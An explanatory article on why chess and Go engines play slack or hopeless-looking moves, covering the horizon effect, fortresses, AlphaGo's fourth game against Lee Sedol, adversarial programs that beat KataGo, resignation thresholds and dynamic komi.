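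According to the release notes for Stockfish 17.1, version 17 improved the lines the engine displays. When the engine announces a mate, the line now runs all the way to checkmate, so an observer can see whether an odd-looking move is part of a forced win.

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, had a more serious problem with wandering. Like AlphaGo, it combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search and rates positions from −1 to +1. A certain win in 3 moves and a certain win in 60 both get +1, so the rating gives the engine no reason to prefer the shorter one. Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) announced a "moves left head", an extra network output that predicts how much longer the game will last. The developers hoped it would shorten wins and reduce shuffling, both in play and in the games used to train new networks.

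Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters* explains how the search uses this prediction. A winning move earns a bonus if it is expected to shorten the game, but only when the engine's rating is above 0.80 (an average result of 90%). The bonus grows with the number of half-moves saved, up to a limit of 0.03. For season 26 of TCEC, Leela Chess Zero used a rate of 0.0027 per half-move, so a move expected to save ten half-moves in a completely won position gained 0.027.

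On Leela's scale, a bonus of 0.03 equals 1.5 percentage points of average result. That is enough to decide between nearly tied moves, but not to override a clearly better one. It can also outweigh a small real difference in safety, so Leela may choose a slightly riskier move to win faster.

Other default settings also discourage wandering. Leela's search scores a position that has occurred twice as a draw, which makes repeating positions unattractive in a won game. When the search finds a forced mate, it records the result as certain instead of averaging it with less reliable estimates. In tablebase endings, Leela's search isn't limited to the winning moves with the shortest distance to zeroing. Users can turn on that limit for faster play, but the developers warn that the moves it produces are not necessarily optimal.

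yurikvelo and Richardson, in *Lc0 Game Length*, discuss the moves-left output. Richardson's impression is that it didn't make Leela stronger but did reduce the "trolling" for which the engine was known. If so, most of Leela's wandering was probably harmless, since otherwise fixing it should have won more games. But test matches may not reveal the cost. yurikvelo points out that a game may end by adjudication, for example when one side is five pawns ahead, rather than by mate. Adjudication would award the win before the engine had a chance to spoil it.

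### Evidence that engines simplify when ahead

Although engines can wander when they are winning, Cerioli, Lee and Servedio (2025) found in *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* that both humans and engines simplify once a win or a forced draw is favoured. They compared 1,200 grandmaster games with 1,200 TCEC games played by Stockfish and Leela. For each position, they drew a network of the pieces and contested squares, linked by attacks, defences and control of empty squares. They measured tension as the largest eigenvalue of the network's matrix, a number that rises as the links become denser.

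Cerioli and colleagues also tracked Stockfish's evaluation of each game. The evaluations of decisive and drawn games began to diverge around move 15, before tension peaked and then fell. They conclude that simplification follows from an advantage rather than creating it, which matches the standard advice to trade pieces when ahead.

But the order of events doesn't show that the leader simplified on purpose, because tension also falls when the leader captures pieces for free or when the loser has to trade. The engines also simplified less than the grandmasters, keeping more pieces on the board and letting tension fall more slowly. Cerioli and colleagues suggest that engines have less need to simplify because they calculate well in complicated positions. A winning engine that keeps the position complicated may look careless to a human even when it is very unlikely to make a mistake.

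The finding is also compatible with shuffling, since an engine can trade down to a won ending and then waste thirty moves there. A network with few pieces will have low tension whether or not the side that is ahead is making progress. The averages come from games between strong engines that use search, so they are weak evidence about a searchless program like the one Ruoss and colleagues built.

Engines with tablebases have an extra reason to simplify. According to revoof, an engine consults the win, draw and loss tables very often during its search to decide which endings to aim for. If giving up a piece leads to a seven-piece ending that the tables list as won, the engine can do so without risk. A human in the same position would usually do better to keep the piece.

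## Why do engines play hopeless-looking moves when they are losing?

In a lost position no move is an error by the true-value standard, even one that gives away a queen for nothing. The moves still differ in how often a real opponent will go wrong after them. Let P(r) be the probability that the opponent answers a move with reply r, and S(r) the chance of saving the game after that reply. The move is then worth the sum over all replies:

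Σ P(r) · S(r)

In a lost position, every move is worth zero against a perfect opponent, who will never give up the win. If the opponent can make mistakes, a move's value depends on what that opponent tends to overlook.

Suppose a losing player has three moves to choose from, and the opponent has 30 legal replies to each. After a crude threat, only one reply keeps the opponent's win, but it is obvious. After a trap, three replies keep the win, all hard to see. After a quiet move, 25 replies keep the win.

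| Move | Replies that keep the win | How often a random opponent errs | How often a strong engine errs | How often this human errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude threat | 1 of 30 | 97% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Trap | 3 of 30 | 90% | 0% | 30% |
| Quiet move | 25 of 30 | 17% | 0% | 2% |

The trap is by far the best try against this human. A program that assumes strong replies rates all three moves the same. A program that relies on random playouts chooses the crude threat, which almost never works.

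### Estimates close to zero

Engines rarely rate a losing position at exactly zero, because they haven't searched it to the end. But the ratings of different moves get closer together near zero, as they do near one, and Althöfer's race program played lazily when it was behind as well as when it was ahead.

*Lee Sedol wins game 4, humanity may not yet be complete toast* (Smith, 2016) gives the example of a position that an engine rates at 0.05 with an error of 0.03. Suppose one move really offers a 6% chance of winning and another 4%, and each estimate has an independent error of about three percentage points. The engine will prefer the worse move about one time in three.

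A losing engine would not so often pick moves that a beginner could refute unless the errors in its estimates favoured bad moves. If it simply rated all moves about the same, its play would be aimless.

### Choosing the move it misjudges most

The engine usually gives the best move the highest rating when the moves differ a lot in quality, but when they are all about equally bad, the highest rating usually goes to the move it has overrated most. If 50 moves each have a real chance of 5%, and the engine's estimates again have independent errors of three percentage points, the highest of the 50 ratings will be about 12% on average. The engine plays that move because of the error in its rating, although it is no better than the other 49.

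Engines' play looks worse when they are losing than when they are winning because they choose the move they rate highest. When every move loses, an evaluation error can only raise a move's rating, so the engine tends to choose a move whose refutation it has missed. Errors can only lower ratings when every move wins, so the engine then tends to choose a move it has correctly evaluated as winning.

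Baudiš saw playout engines make such moves when they were far behind. The move with the highest win probability tended to be the one that the simulations "mis-evaluate the most", which the opponent could refute trivially, rather than the sophisticated trap it would ideally be. A one-move threat is a likely candidate because partly random playouts will often miss the only correct answer. Programmers can add rules to the playouts, such as answering a threat of capture, but Baudiš warns that such rules always get some positions wrong.

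An overrated move can still be a good gamble if the opponent overrates it too. A copy of the engine may also miss the refutation because it has the same blind spots, but a human has different ones and may see it immediately.

Strong human players behave differently when they are far behind. According to Baudiš, they wait patiently in handicap games and catch up gradually as the opponent makes mistakes, while in even games they try to set up complications that are hard to read. Waiting works in a handicap game because the weaker opponent will make mistakes unprompted. A search that assumes strong replies does not factor in those mistakes, so it finds no benefit in waiting for them.

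### Pushing the loss out of sight

Early chess programs often threw away material to postpone a loss they could not prevent. Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, named this the horizon effect. A program that can't search to the end of the game stops at some point and scores the positions it has reached, mostly by counting material, so nothing that happens later affects the score. If the program is about to lose a piece, it can insert moves that the opponent has to answer until the loss falls beyond the point where the search stops.

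*Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner, 1974) gives an example in which Black's pawns are about to trap a white bishop on a4. The program, playing White, searches three half-moves ahead and then checks only captures. If the bishop retreats to b3 at once, Black attacks it by moving a pawn to c4, and the search shows that the bishop will be lost. The program instead finds a pawn move to e5, which attacks a knight. Black takes the pawn and the bishop retreats to b3, which uses up the three half-moves. Black's pawn move to c4 isn't a capture, so the final check leaves it out, and the program evaluates the line as losing a pawn but saving the bishop.

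On the next turn, the bishop still cannot be saved. The program gives up a rook for a bishop because that again delays the loss beyond its horizon. Berliner had seen programs carry on like this for five or six moves, going from well ahead to hopelessly behind. One program of the 1960s searched two half-moves further along its preferred line before settling on it. This allowed it to detect delays of this length, but it still missed threats that took longer to carry out.

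The horizon effect can cause real errors as well as harmless delays. *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020) shows a position in which Black is about to lose a rook but can win easily by letting it go. Many programs of the early 1980s gave up four pawns, one after another, to keep the rook a little longer, and only drew. A modern engine needs only a second or two to find a forced mate in 14 moves in this position.

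Friedel also used the effect to set a trap. In another position, White could capture a black knight in the corner, but Black's pawns would then win the game. Friedel moved the white king away instead of capturing the knight. The chess computer, set to a low level, now detected the threat of capture and gave up two pawns to delay it, which allowed White to draw. The king move would have been pointless against a competent human. Friedel chose it because of what this opponent would overlook, a factor that engines don't consider when choosing their own moves.

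Modern chess engines also give up pieces to postpone mate, but usually because they have found the mate. If a mate scores 10,000 minus the number of half-moves it takes, an engine about to be mated in three moves has a score of −9,994. If it can delay the mate until the fourth move by sacrificing its queen, its score improves to −9,992, because the lost queen isn't counted. Against perfect play the sacrifice doesn't change the result, but a human who might have missed the mate in three will have little trouble winning with an extra queen.

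Monte Carlo tree search has no fixed depth, but it too has a horizon. Baudiš describes a 2011 game in which Pachi, playing Black, rated a white group as almost dead because White usually defended it at the wrong point in the playouts. Given time, the search found White's correct defence to the Black move it was examining. That move's rating then fell, and the search switched to a different Black move and had to find the same defence again. The defence was therefore still left to the playouts, which kept misplaying it.

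Baudiš attributes most losses by such programs to this effect. The program avoids playing in the area it has misjudged, while its overall rating still treats that area as unclear or favourable. It corrects the rating only when the opponent plays there, or when so few moves remain that the search has nothing else to try. By then it may be too late to save the game.

### AlphaGo's fourth game

AlphaGo had won the first three games of its match against Lee Sedol when it played Black in the fourth on 13 March 2016. Lee took territory along the edges and in the corners, let AlphaGo build up influence at the top and in the centre, and then invaded. Go players call this strategy amashi, and American Go E-Journal reports that it reminded Redmond of Honinbo Shuwa, a 19th-century Japanese master. The strategy did not seem to be working. Hassabis (2016) writes in *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* that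 AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of the game.

At move 78, Lee wedged a white stone between two black stones in the centre, at L11. AlphaGo answered at K10, and Lee's surrounded stones eventually broke out. Gu Li called the wedge a divine move. The same day, apetresc (2016) asked fellow players in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* whether the wedge would have worked if AlphaGo had answered at L10, directly below it.

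Lee's move 78 probably would not have worked if AlphaGo had answered at L10. Kim Myungwan, a 9 dan professional, found nothing good for White after L10, and another professional who looked for a continuation also failed, though one player relayed a line in which White would have kept the game fairly close. L10 was hard to find, since An Younggil, an 8 dan professional, did not see it while watching. Lee said afterwards that move 78 was the only move he had, and was puzzled by all the praise for it. Solomon, in a discussion thread, called it Lee's best move and the one most likely to make AlphaGo go wrong.

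Lee was therefore probably in a lost position when he played the wedge, the most famous move of the game. If so, the wedge was no better than any other move under perfect play, but it won the game against AlphaGo.

According to NPR (2016), Hassabis tweeted during the game that AlphaGo's mistake came at move 79. The value network's output was around 70% then and did not drop sharply until move 87. Hassabis had first written that AlphaGo "thought" it was doing well, then clarified that he meant only the value network's output.

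After the drop, AlphaGo made a series of very bad moves between moves 87 and 101, and Lee was ahead by move 92. Yoon (2016), in *Go champion strikes back to score first victory against AI*, reports several "strange" moves in the middle of the game. Smith saw some moves that even a weak player could tell were pointless, and others that forced a reply but were trivially easy to answer. AlphaGo played some good tactics between moves 131 and 141 but could not catch up, and it resigned after Lee's move 180.

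### Why AlphaGo missed the answer to move 78

The error at move 79 and the strange moves after move 87 need separate explanations, because AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning was still high when it made the error.

AlphaGo gave the wedge a probability of less than 1 in 10,000, according to an interview with Hassabis that Uberdude cites in the forum thread. If a search divides its simulations roughly in proportion to these probabilities, such a move would get about ten out of 100,000. AlphaGo may therefore have allowed the wedge without searching it in depth.

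But the wedge was already on the board when AlphaGo chose move 79. Uberdude suggests that AlphaGo had little analysis to draw on at that point. Monte Carlo tree search can reuse the part of its tree that follows the opponent's actual move, but after such an unexpected move, that part would have been very small. AlphaGo still spent only its usual one minute or so on the reply.

yoyoma replied that more time would probably not have helped. The rating stayed high until move 87, so AlphaGo still hadn't seen the problem after several more moves had been played and it had searched again on each turn. A search from move 79 would have had to find the same problem from further away. This resembles the Pachi example, where the rating corrected itself only once play had resolved the misjudged area. The forum players were working from the moves, the clock times and a few remarks by Hassabis. On the morning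 after the game, American Go E-Journal reports, leading members of DeepMind's team were still going over the key positions with Redmond to understand what had happened.

According to beSUCCESS, Hassabis said at the press conference that Lee's brilliant play had "pressured" AlphaGo into mistakes. A player in the forum objected that a program can't feel pressure. The word fits in a looser sense, because Lee had made the position too complicated for AlphaGo's search to evaluate reliably.

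### Why AlphaGo's play fell apart

Smith blames the strange moves on flat estimates, which the value network corrects only in part, so that the program chooses largely at random.

This is unlikely to be the main cause. AlphaGo reportedly resigned in this match when its estimated win probability fell below 20%, rather than the 10% given in DeepMind's paper. It played on for more than 90 moves after the drop, so its estimate presumably stayed above 20% for most of that time. At a win probability of 20%, an engine needs about 1.6 times as many playouts as in an even game to detect the same gain in points, so its choice of move is somewhat less reliable but far from random.

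Another explanation is that AlphaGo was gambling. An engine built only to win loses nothing by turning a narrow defeat into a heavy one, so it may as well invade every territory in case one invasion works. Many of these invasions would be reasonable even though they would look absurd to a player who is counting points.

This defence is weak because some of the moves destroyed AlphaGo's own chances. apetresc complained that it "threw away all the aji it had in the position". Aji is the potential left in a position, such as a weakness in the opponent's stones that a player might exploit later. A forcing move often uses up that potential, because the opponent's answer repairs the weakness. Good players who are behind save such moves until they can gain something from them.

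Some late moves, including move 175, also seem to have used up AlphaGo's own ko threats. In a ko, the players could capture and recapture a single stone forever, so the rules require a player to move elsewhere before recapturing. The player looks for a ko threat, a move the opponent has to answer, and the side with more threats usually wins the fight. A player who is behind may need to win such a fight to catch up. Using up the threats early makes this harder whether the opponent is a human or a copy of AlphaGo, so mistaken assumptions about the opponent don't explain these moves either.

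Some of the moves may also have been errors by the stricter standard. An thought that AlphaGo finally lost the game at move 105. If so, the position was still winnable after move 101, and a bad move could still make it worse.

The horizon effect fits the evidence best. Each forcing move and its answer delayed the point at which AlphaGo's losses in the centre became clear, so lines with such exchanges would have looked better than they were. The exchanges also lost aji and ko threats, but the damage would show only many moves later. David Ormerod, who commented on the match for Go Game Guru, considered moves 87 to 101 typical mistakes of programs based on Monte Carlo tree search. AlphaGo was less prone to such mistakes than earlier programs because its networks, trained partly on expert games, usually predicted the obvious replies. The simplest forcing moves are therefore easier to explain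 as delays than as threats whose answers AlphaGo missed.

AlphaGo also failed to exploit Lee's shortage of time. Lee had used up the main two hours and two of the three one-minute overtime periods, so he had to play every move within a minute. According to Smith, AlphaGo had used only about an hour when Lee took a lead of perhaps two to five points. Smith argues that a top human in AlphaGo's place would have used the spare hour to prepare a difficult problem, then played it out quickly so that Lee could not think on the opponent's time. AlphaGo instead played easy forcing moves, which gave Lee a rest. Its search did not account for how little time Lee had left, or for the possibility that a tired human might find one position harder than another with the same rating.

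### What later engines make of the game

Later engines handle move 78, the wedge, better. *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), a review of the game with KataGo on the website AI Sensei, reports that KataGo would have kept a comfortable lead as Black after the move. This supports the professionals who thought the wedge fails against the right answer.

Another player gave the position before move 78 to Leela Zero, using one of its smaller networks. After about five million playouts, the engine had not explored the wedge at all. If the wedge fails against correct play, ignoring it is not an error by the true-value standard. But an engine that ignored it while advising Lee would not have suggested the one move known to have beaten AlphaGo.

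A 2026 match shows how a current engine plays from behind. KataGo gave Shin Jinseo, the world's top player, a two-stone handicap, so the engine started about 18 points behind. Shin lost the first game and won the next two, the last by 11.5 points. In *go lives*, Lantz interviewed the Go teacher Nate Morse about the match, and Morse describes nothing like AlphaGo's collapse. In the second game, KataGo made some moves in a late fight that may have slightly lowered its chances, and users who ran the engine for longer at home found different moves. Morse hesitated to call KataGo's moves mistakes because it "was losing the whole time".

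KataGo looked for complications, as a human would from behind, but in the second game it chose the wrong kind for Shin. It entered one of the longest and most intricate corner sequences in Go. According to Morse, such a sequence should be very hard to work out at the board, but Shin had memorised the correct moves, partly by studying with KataGo, and played them perfectly. The sequence also filled much of the board, leaving KataGo less room to catch up. KataGo has a mode for games against weaker players, but the organisers did not use it at full strength. The engine also had no information that its opponent was human or might know the sequence by heart.

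## When is the engine wrong that the game is settled?

An engine that rates a position as won has no reason to look for a safer win, so if the rating is wrong, slack moves that are normally harmless can become real errors. In its fourth game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo estimated its chance of winning at only about 70% before its position collapsed. Engines have also drawn or lost games in which they rated their chance of winning above 99%.

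### Fortresses in chess

In a chess fortress, the attacker may be far ahead in material, but the defender can hold a draw by moving a piece back and forth. Engines often rate such positions as won because the attacker still has the extra material at the end of every line they search. Searching further doesn't help until the search reaches a draw by the fifty-move rule, which the attacker can postpone with a pawn move or a capture.

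Monroe and Chalmers describe a game between Leela and Stockfish in which Leela was losing but built a fortress and drew. At one point only one king move held the draw. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions from there and evaluated its position as seven pawns ahead. Its evaluation stayed above three pawns, which corresponds to a win probability of over 99%, for more than 100 moves.

If Leela's position was lost at first, Stockfish made an error by the true-value standard, because at some point it let a win become a draw. The danger did not show in its evaluation. When an engine evaluates two lines as seven pawns ahead, those scores give it no reason to avoid the one that allows a fortress.

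Monroe and Chalmers also gave the position to the largest network they had trained, without any search. It assigned the king move a prior of 92.8% and predicted a 76% chance of a draw and a 22% chance of a loss. The game shows that an engine's rating can still be wrong after an enormous search, but they chose it to illustrate their network's strengths, so it can't show how often either engine misjudges a fortress.

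*Diversifying AI* (2023) tested Stockfish on variations of a chess puzzle named after the physicist Roger Penrose. In one of them, Black has a queen, two rooks, a bishop and eight pawns against White's four pawns. But Black's king, queen and rooks are stuck behind their own pawns, and the game is a draw. Stockfish rated this position correctly. Adding a ninth black pawn, which is impossible in a real game, left the position a draw, but Stockfish no longer rated it as one. The paper suggests that engines may misjudge such positions once the material difference passes some threshold.

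Stockfish made the opposite mistake in another variation. A white knight prevented the fortress and White could win, but Stockfish rated the position as a draw.

Trapped pieces can mislead engines in real games too. In another game that Monroe and Chalmers describe, Leela shut in one of Stockfish's rooks with a pawn move. Although Stockfish was searching hundreds of millions of positions, its rating of the position didn't turn negative until several moves later, and it lost.

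*PAWN* (2026) gives Stockfish 18, the newest version, a rating of 3692, and the original version a rating of 2747. These ratings depend on the results of whole games, and fortresses decide few games. An engine could therefore gain hundreds of rating points without getting better at recognising fortresses.

### A weak program that beats KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker program to find positions that KataGo misjudges. Most strong Go engines learn by playing against themselves, but the attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

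The attacker started with a random network and would at first have lost every game against a strong opponent. So Wang and colleagues trained it against an early, weak version of KataGo, then against stronger versions as it improved. They then let the strongest version search more and more before each move. The training took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The finished attacker won all 1,000 games against KataGo playing without search. It won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, which Wang and colleagues estimate already makes KataGo much stronger than the best humans. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo ran 10 million simulations per move, which can take over an hour on a powerful home computer.

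The attacker wins by exploiting a specific mistake, but it is bad at Go in general. A novice on the team beat it, and it had a beginner's rank after more than 2,300 games against the public on a Go server.

The attacker places a small group of stones that looks dead. KataGo surrounds the group, and its surrounding stones join into a ring. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from the outside and captures it, which is usually enough to win the game. David Wu, known online as lightvector, suspects that the network fails to register where the ring begins. It may count the ring's liberties, the empty points next to it, several times and so rate the ring as much safer than it is.

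Wang and colleagues checked that the ring shape was responsible. In a position from a real game, they changed the colour of one stone to break the ring. This changed the score by at most one point and left the best moves and the safety of every group the same, but many versions of KataGo still rated the two positions very differently.

### KataGo's estimate before the collapse

In games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its win probability at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often fell sharply only one move before the attacker captured the ring, though in some games it swung wildly first.

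Wang and colleagues describe one game in detail. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passed 90% before move 10 because the attacker opened so badly. The attacker set up the small group at move 20 and began the encirclement at move 74. KataGo could not recover after the attacker's move 189. Before then, it could have saved the ring and won by a huge margin with moves that a person who had played for only a few months might have found.

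By the time KataGo's estimate of its winning chances fell, it was usually too late to save the game. A Go expert on the team examined 25 games that the attacker won against KataGo running a fairly small search, and looked for the last point at which KataGo could still have won. On average, this came 6.4 moves before the capture. In another 25 games, where KataGo ran 10 million simulations per move, the average was 8.4 moves. The attacker beat this larger search with traps that took more moves to complete.

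KataGo's play in these games could be mistaken for ordinary slack play by an engine with a large lead. It left some of the attacker's moves unanswered, which would have been fine if the ring had been safe, but it was not.

Defensive moves that look unnecessary can protect an engine against this kind of mistake. Partway through training, the attacker used an earlier method, capturing large groups that were short of liberties. This worked against strong versions of KataGo playing without search, but became less effective against a much weaker early version. The team's expert noticed that the weak version made many defensive moves when far ahead, even when other moves were worth more points. Some of these moves happened to save the group under attack. This explanation comes from reading a sample of games, and the team did not test it separately.

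SAI gained little or no safety from the points it gave up, but its opponent was weak and was not looking for its blind spots. Giving up points for safety is more useful when an engine may have misjudged the position, but only if the safer moves protect the stones that are actually at risk. KataGo rated the ring of stones as safe, so it had no reason to defend it.

People can use the same method. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 against a KataGo program on a public server, without computer help. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine handicap stones. A human professional with that lead would almost never lose.

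Rings of this kind are rare in normal play, so an estimate of 99% can still be accurate on average. If such rings decided one game in 10,000, KataGo could misjudge all of those games and its average accuracy would barely change. But the same estimate is nearly useless against an opponent who creates a ring in every game.

### Attempts to fix the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with rings to start 0.08% of its training games. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new attackers against the improved versions (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024).

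They also tried two defences of their own. In the first, over nine rounds, they alternated between training KataGo to resist the latest attacker and training the attacker to beat the new KataGo. In the second, they built a Go engine around a transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's type of network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods. The table shows how the new attackers did.

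| Defending engine | Attack | Simulations per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer engine | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

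Each defence worked against the attacks it was trained on. The May 2024 version of KataGo, for example, lost only 3% of games to the ring attacker that had beaten the December 2023 version 65% of the time. But a retrained attacker succeeded again with a larger, more elongated ring. To a human, the rings look much alike and are about equally easy to defend against.

The transformer's losses suggest that KataGo's type of network is not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead. An engine that plays only copies of itself may never face an opponent that attacks a ring properly, so its training does little to teach it how to judge one.

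In the gift attack, which doesn't use a ring, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, apparently predicting that it can take one back. But the recapture would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid, so one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, shows one such game, in which KataGo's win probability had reached 98% by move 24.

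A game can also be lost long before the loss is obvious on the board. *Iterated adversarial training*, another page on the website, describes a game against the version of KataGo that had gone through nine rounds of defence. At move 232, KataGo could still have saved its ring, but it played elsewhere. Soon the ring could no longer be saved, though the attacker didn't capture it until move 341.

Tseng and colleagues did not test the larger networks that KataGo began releasing in May 2024, so their results don't show how vulnerable today's versions are. KataGo's strength in ordinary games doesn't show this either, because the versions that lost to these attackers were also far stronger than any human.

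### Passing too early

Before Wang and colleagues' method discovered the ring, it produced a simpler attacker that got KataGo to pass at the wrong time. KataGo passed while it controlled most of the board. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game, and the attacker won on the count.

The result depended on the scoring rules. After a game, people normally agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. The games against KataGo used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which computer Go often uses because a program can apply them automatically. Under these rules, every stone still on the board counts as alive except the few that a strict test proves dead, and an empty area that touches both colours counts for neither player. A player who passes without capturing a few doomed stones can therefore lose the points for a large territory around them.

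Wang and colleagues examined 250 games against KataGo without search. KataGo lost the 247 games in which it passed and won the other three. After its last move before the end, it always estimated its win probability at above 99.5%. On average, it predicted a win by about 134 points when it was one move away from losing by about 86.

Critics called these wins a technicality. If the games were scored the way people usually score them, the attacker's scattered stones would be removed from the board and KataGo would win easily. KataGo also has optional settings that make it pass earlier, as a human would, and some readers suspected that these settings caused the losses.

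Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched those settings off. KataGo's network also receives the scoring rules as an input, and it trained on these rules at least as often as on any other set. When they let KataGo pass only once a pass could no longer change the result, it won all 1,600 games against the same attacker.

The pass was therefore a real error under the rules used, since KataGo had a winning position and passing lost the game. The critics are right that the error reveals little about KataGo's ability to fight for territory. It is also easy to correct, because even a small search can look ahead to the opponent's pass and the final count. The attacker could no longer win once KataGo ran at least 32 simulations per move. The ring attack works against much larger searches, and it doesn't depend on a dispute over dead stones, because the attacker captures the ring.

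The ban on early passing created a new weakness. In a seki, two opposing groups share their last empty points, and whichever player moves there first loses stones, so neither should. Wang and colleagues show a position in which KataGo, as Black, should pass because nothing useful is left to play. The normal version passes and wins by 8.5 points, but the version that can't pass has to play in the seki and loses by 25.5.

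### When should an engine resign?

Resigning depends on the engine's rating of the position more than any other decision does, because it ends the game before anyone can find out whether the rating was wrong. The original AlphaGo resigned when its rating fell below a fixed threshold, but for AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely from games against itself, DeepMind measured how often resigning would have been a mistake.

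To save computing time in training, AlphaGo Zero resigned when its ratings of both the current position and the best move fell below a threshold. But in 10% of the games, DeepMind switched resignation off and let the program play to the end. If a side's ratings fell below the threshold and it still won, the game counted as a false positive. The system adjusted the threshold automatically to keep the share of false positives below 5%.

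Suppose 2,500 games are played to the end, and one side falls below the threshold in 2,000 of them. If that side still wins 60 of those 2,000 games, the false-positive rate is 3%, with a typical sampling error of about 0.4 percentage points. If a side fell below the threshold in only 40 games, the error at the same rate would be about 2.7 percentage points, too large to tell whether the true rate is below 5%.

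If the engine's ratings were accurate, a limit of 5% would put the threshold at about a 5% chance of winning, or −0.9 on AlphaGo's scale. Measuring the rate also works when the ratings are inaccurate. If an engine is too pessimistic and wins 15% of the games it rates at 5%, those wins show up in the test games and the threshold moves down.

Resignation also removes the late stages of one-sided games from the training data, so the network trains on fewer positions in which a player is far ahead or far behind. The games that are played to the end restore some of these positions. Tseng and colleagues mention a related shortcut in KataGo's training, a setting that reduces the search when one side is winning. Resignation and this setting both save computing time on positions that seem settled, but they may leave the engine with less training on them.

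A false-positive rate from self-play applies only to games against a similar opponent. A human makes more mistakes than a copy of the engine, so a position that is hopeless in self-play may still be worth playing on. KataGo won its first handicap game against Shin Jinseo, but with a resignation threshold based on self-play, it might have resigned before making a move.

Self-play can also miss mistakes that both sides share. Suppose one copy of an engine is far behind on points but could win by capturing its opponent's ring. If both copies rate the ring as safe, the copy that is behind won't attack it and will lose. The test would then count resignation as correct, even though that copy could have won.

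Adjudication in chess tournaments carries a similar risk. If the organisers had awarded a win once Stockfish's evaluation alone reached five pawns, Stockfish would have won the game that Leela drew with its fortress. Requiring both engines to agree would probably have prevented this, but only because Leela didn't share Stockfish's mistake.

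## Does changing what the engine maximises make its play look sensible?

If slack moves come from an objective that ignores points, rewarding points should stop them. Go programmers have tried this by adding a reward for score, by changing the komi inside the search and by training networks to predict the score as well as the winner. These changes can make an engine collect more points when it is ahead, but the number of extra games it loses as a result varies a lot. An engine that is behind needs a different change, because extra points don't help it unless they lead to a win.

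### A small bonus for points

Pachi, the playout-era Go engine, counts a simulated win as 1 and a loss as 0. Baudiš set aside 0.04 of that range for the score, so that a big win is worth slightly more than a narrow one. If w is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and s runs from 0 for the heaviest loss to 1 for the biggest win, the reward is in effect

0.96w + 0.04s

The bonus can break an exact tie, but it is usually too small to overcome sampling noise. If s rises evenly over a range of 100 points, a gain of two points adds 0.08 percentage points to a move's value. At a win probability of 0.99, with 1,000 playouts for each move, the typical noise in comparing two moves is about 0.4 percentage points, so the engine will still often pick the worse move.

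Baudiš suggested giving the score more weight in suitable situations, such as late in the game or when few stones are in danger, and thought this could improve both the win rate and how sensible the moves look. Always giving the score a large weight would bring back the problem of the early programs that maximised their average score.

### False points inside the search

Dynamic komi changes the score used in the search but not the reward. If an engine leads by about 20 points, the search can give the opponent 20 extra points. The win probability then falls to about 0.5, where each point affects it most. The extra points exist only in the search, so the real score stays the same and the opponent doesn't need to know about them.

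According to Baudiš, Go players had long suggested this, but programmers were sceptical because it deliberately puts inaccurate values into the search tree. Baudiš tested several versions in Pachi. The simplest is for handicap games and shrinks steadily as the game goes on. If N is the number of handicap stones and m is the move number, the false komi is

7N · (1 − m/200)

up to move 200, and zero after that. With six handicap stones, Pachi as Black starts by giving White 42 false points. By move 100 it gives 21. A handicap stone is worth about 14 points, so the formula cancels only half of Black's advantage even at the start. The exact value per stone mattered little, since anything from 4 to 14 points gave similar results.

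A more flexible version responds to the engine's own win rate. Pachi uses the linear formula for the first 20 moves, then divides the search for each move into short slices and checks the win rate after each one:

- If the win rate is above 0.5, Pachi gives the opponent one more false point.
- If it is below 0.45, Pachi shifts the false komi by one point in its own favour.
- If it is in between, the false komi stays the same.

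Near the end of a game, a single point can turn an almost certain win into an almost certain loss, so the false komi could jump back and forth. To prevent this, Pachi records the false komi at which its win rate dropped below 0.45 and never gives the opponent that many points again.

In this version, the win rate stays near one half whoever is ahead, but an observer can use the false komi as a rough estimate of the lead. If a false komi of 12 points against Pachi brings its win rate to one half, its estimated lead is about 12 points.

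Baudiš compared the versions in even games on a full-size board against GNU Go, an older program that uses traditional search, and against Pachi without dynamic komi. The score-based version in the table moves the false komi towards the average score of the playouts.

| Version of Pachi | Opponent | Minutes per game | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dynamic komi | GNU Go | 3.6 | 27.3% ± 3.2 |
| Score-based | GNU Go | 3.6 | 26.3% ± 2.0 |
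| Win-rate-based | GNU Go | 3.6 | 29.0% ± 2.6 |
| Score-based | Plain Pachi | 3.6 | 46.0% ± 2.0 |
| Win-rate-based | Plain Pachi | 3.6 | 54.2% ± 3.4 |
| Win-rate-based | Plain Pachi | 10 | 55.6% ± 2.2 |
| Win-rate-based | Plain Pachi | 20 | 59.4% ± 3.2 |
| Win-rate-based | Plain Pachi | 30 | 58.3% ± 3.4 |

The win-rate-based version clearly beat plain Pachi, and did somewhat better with more time. Against GNU Go, its gain was less than two percentage points, well within the margin of error, although Baudiš believed from many other tests that there was a small real improvement. The results against GNU Go are better evidence of general strength, because a new version of a program can beat the old one by exploiting weaknesses that other opponents don't have.

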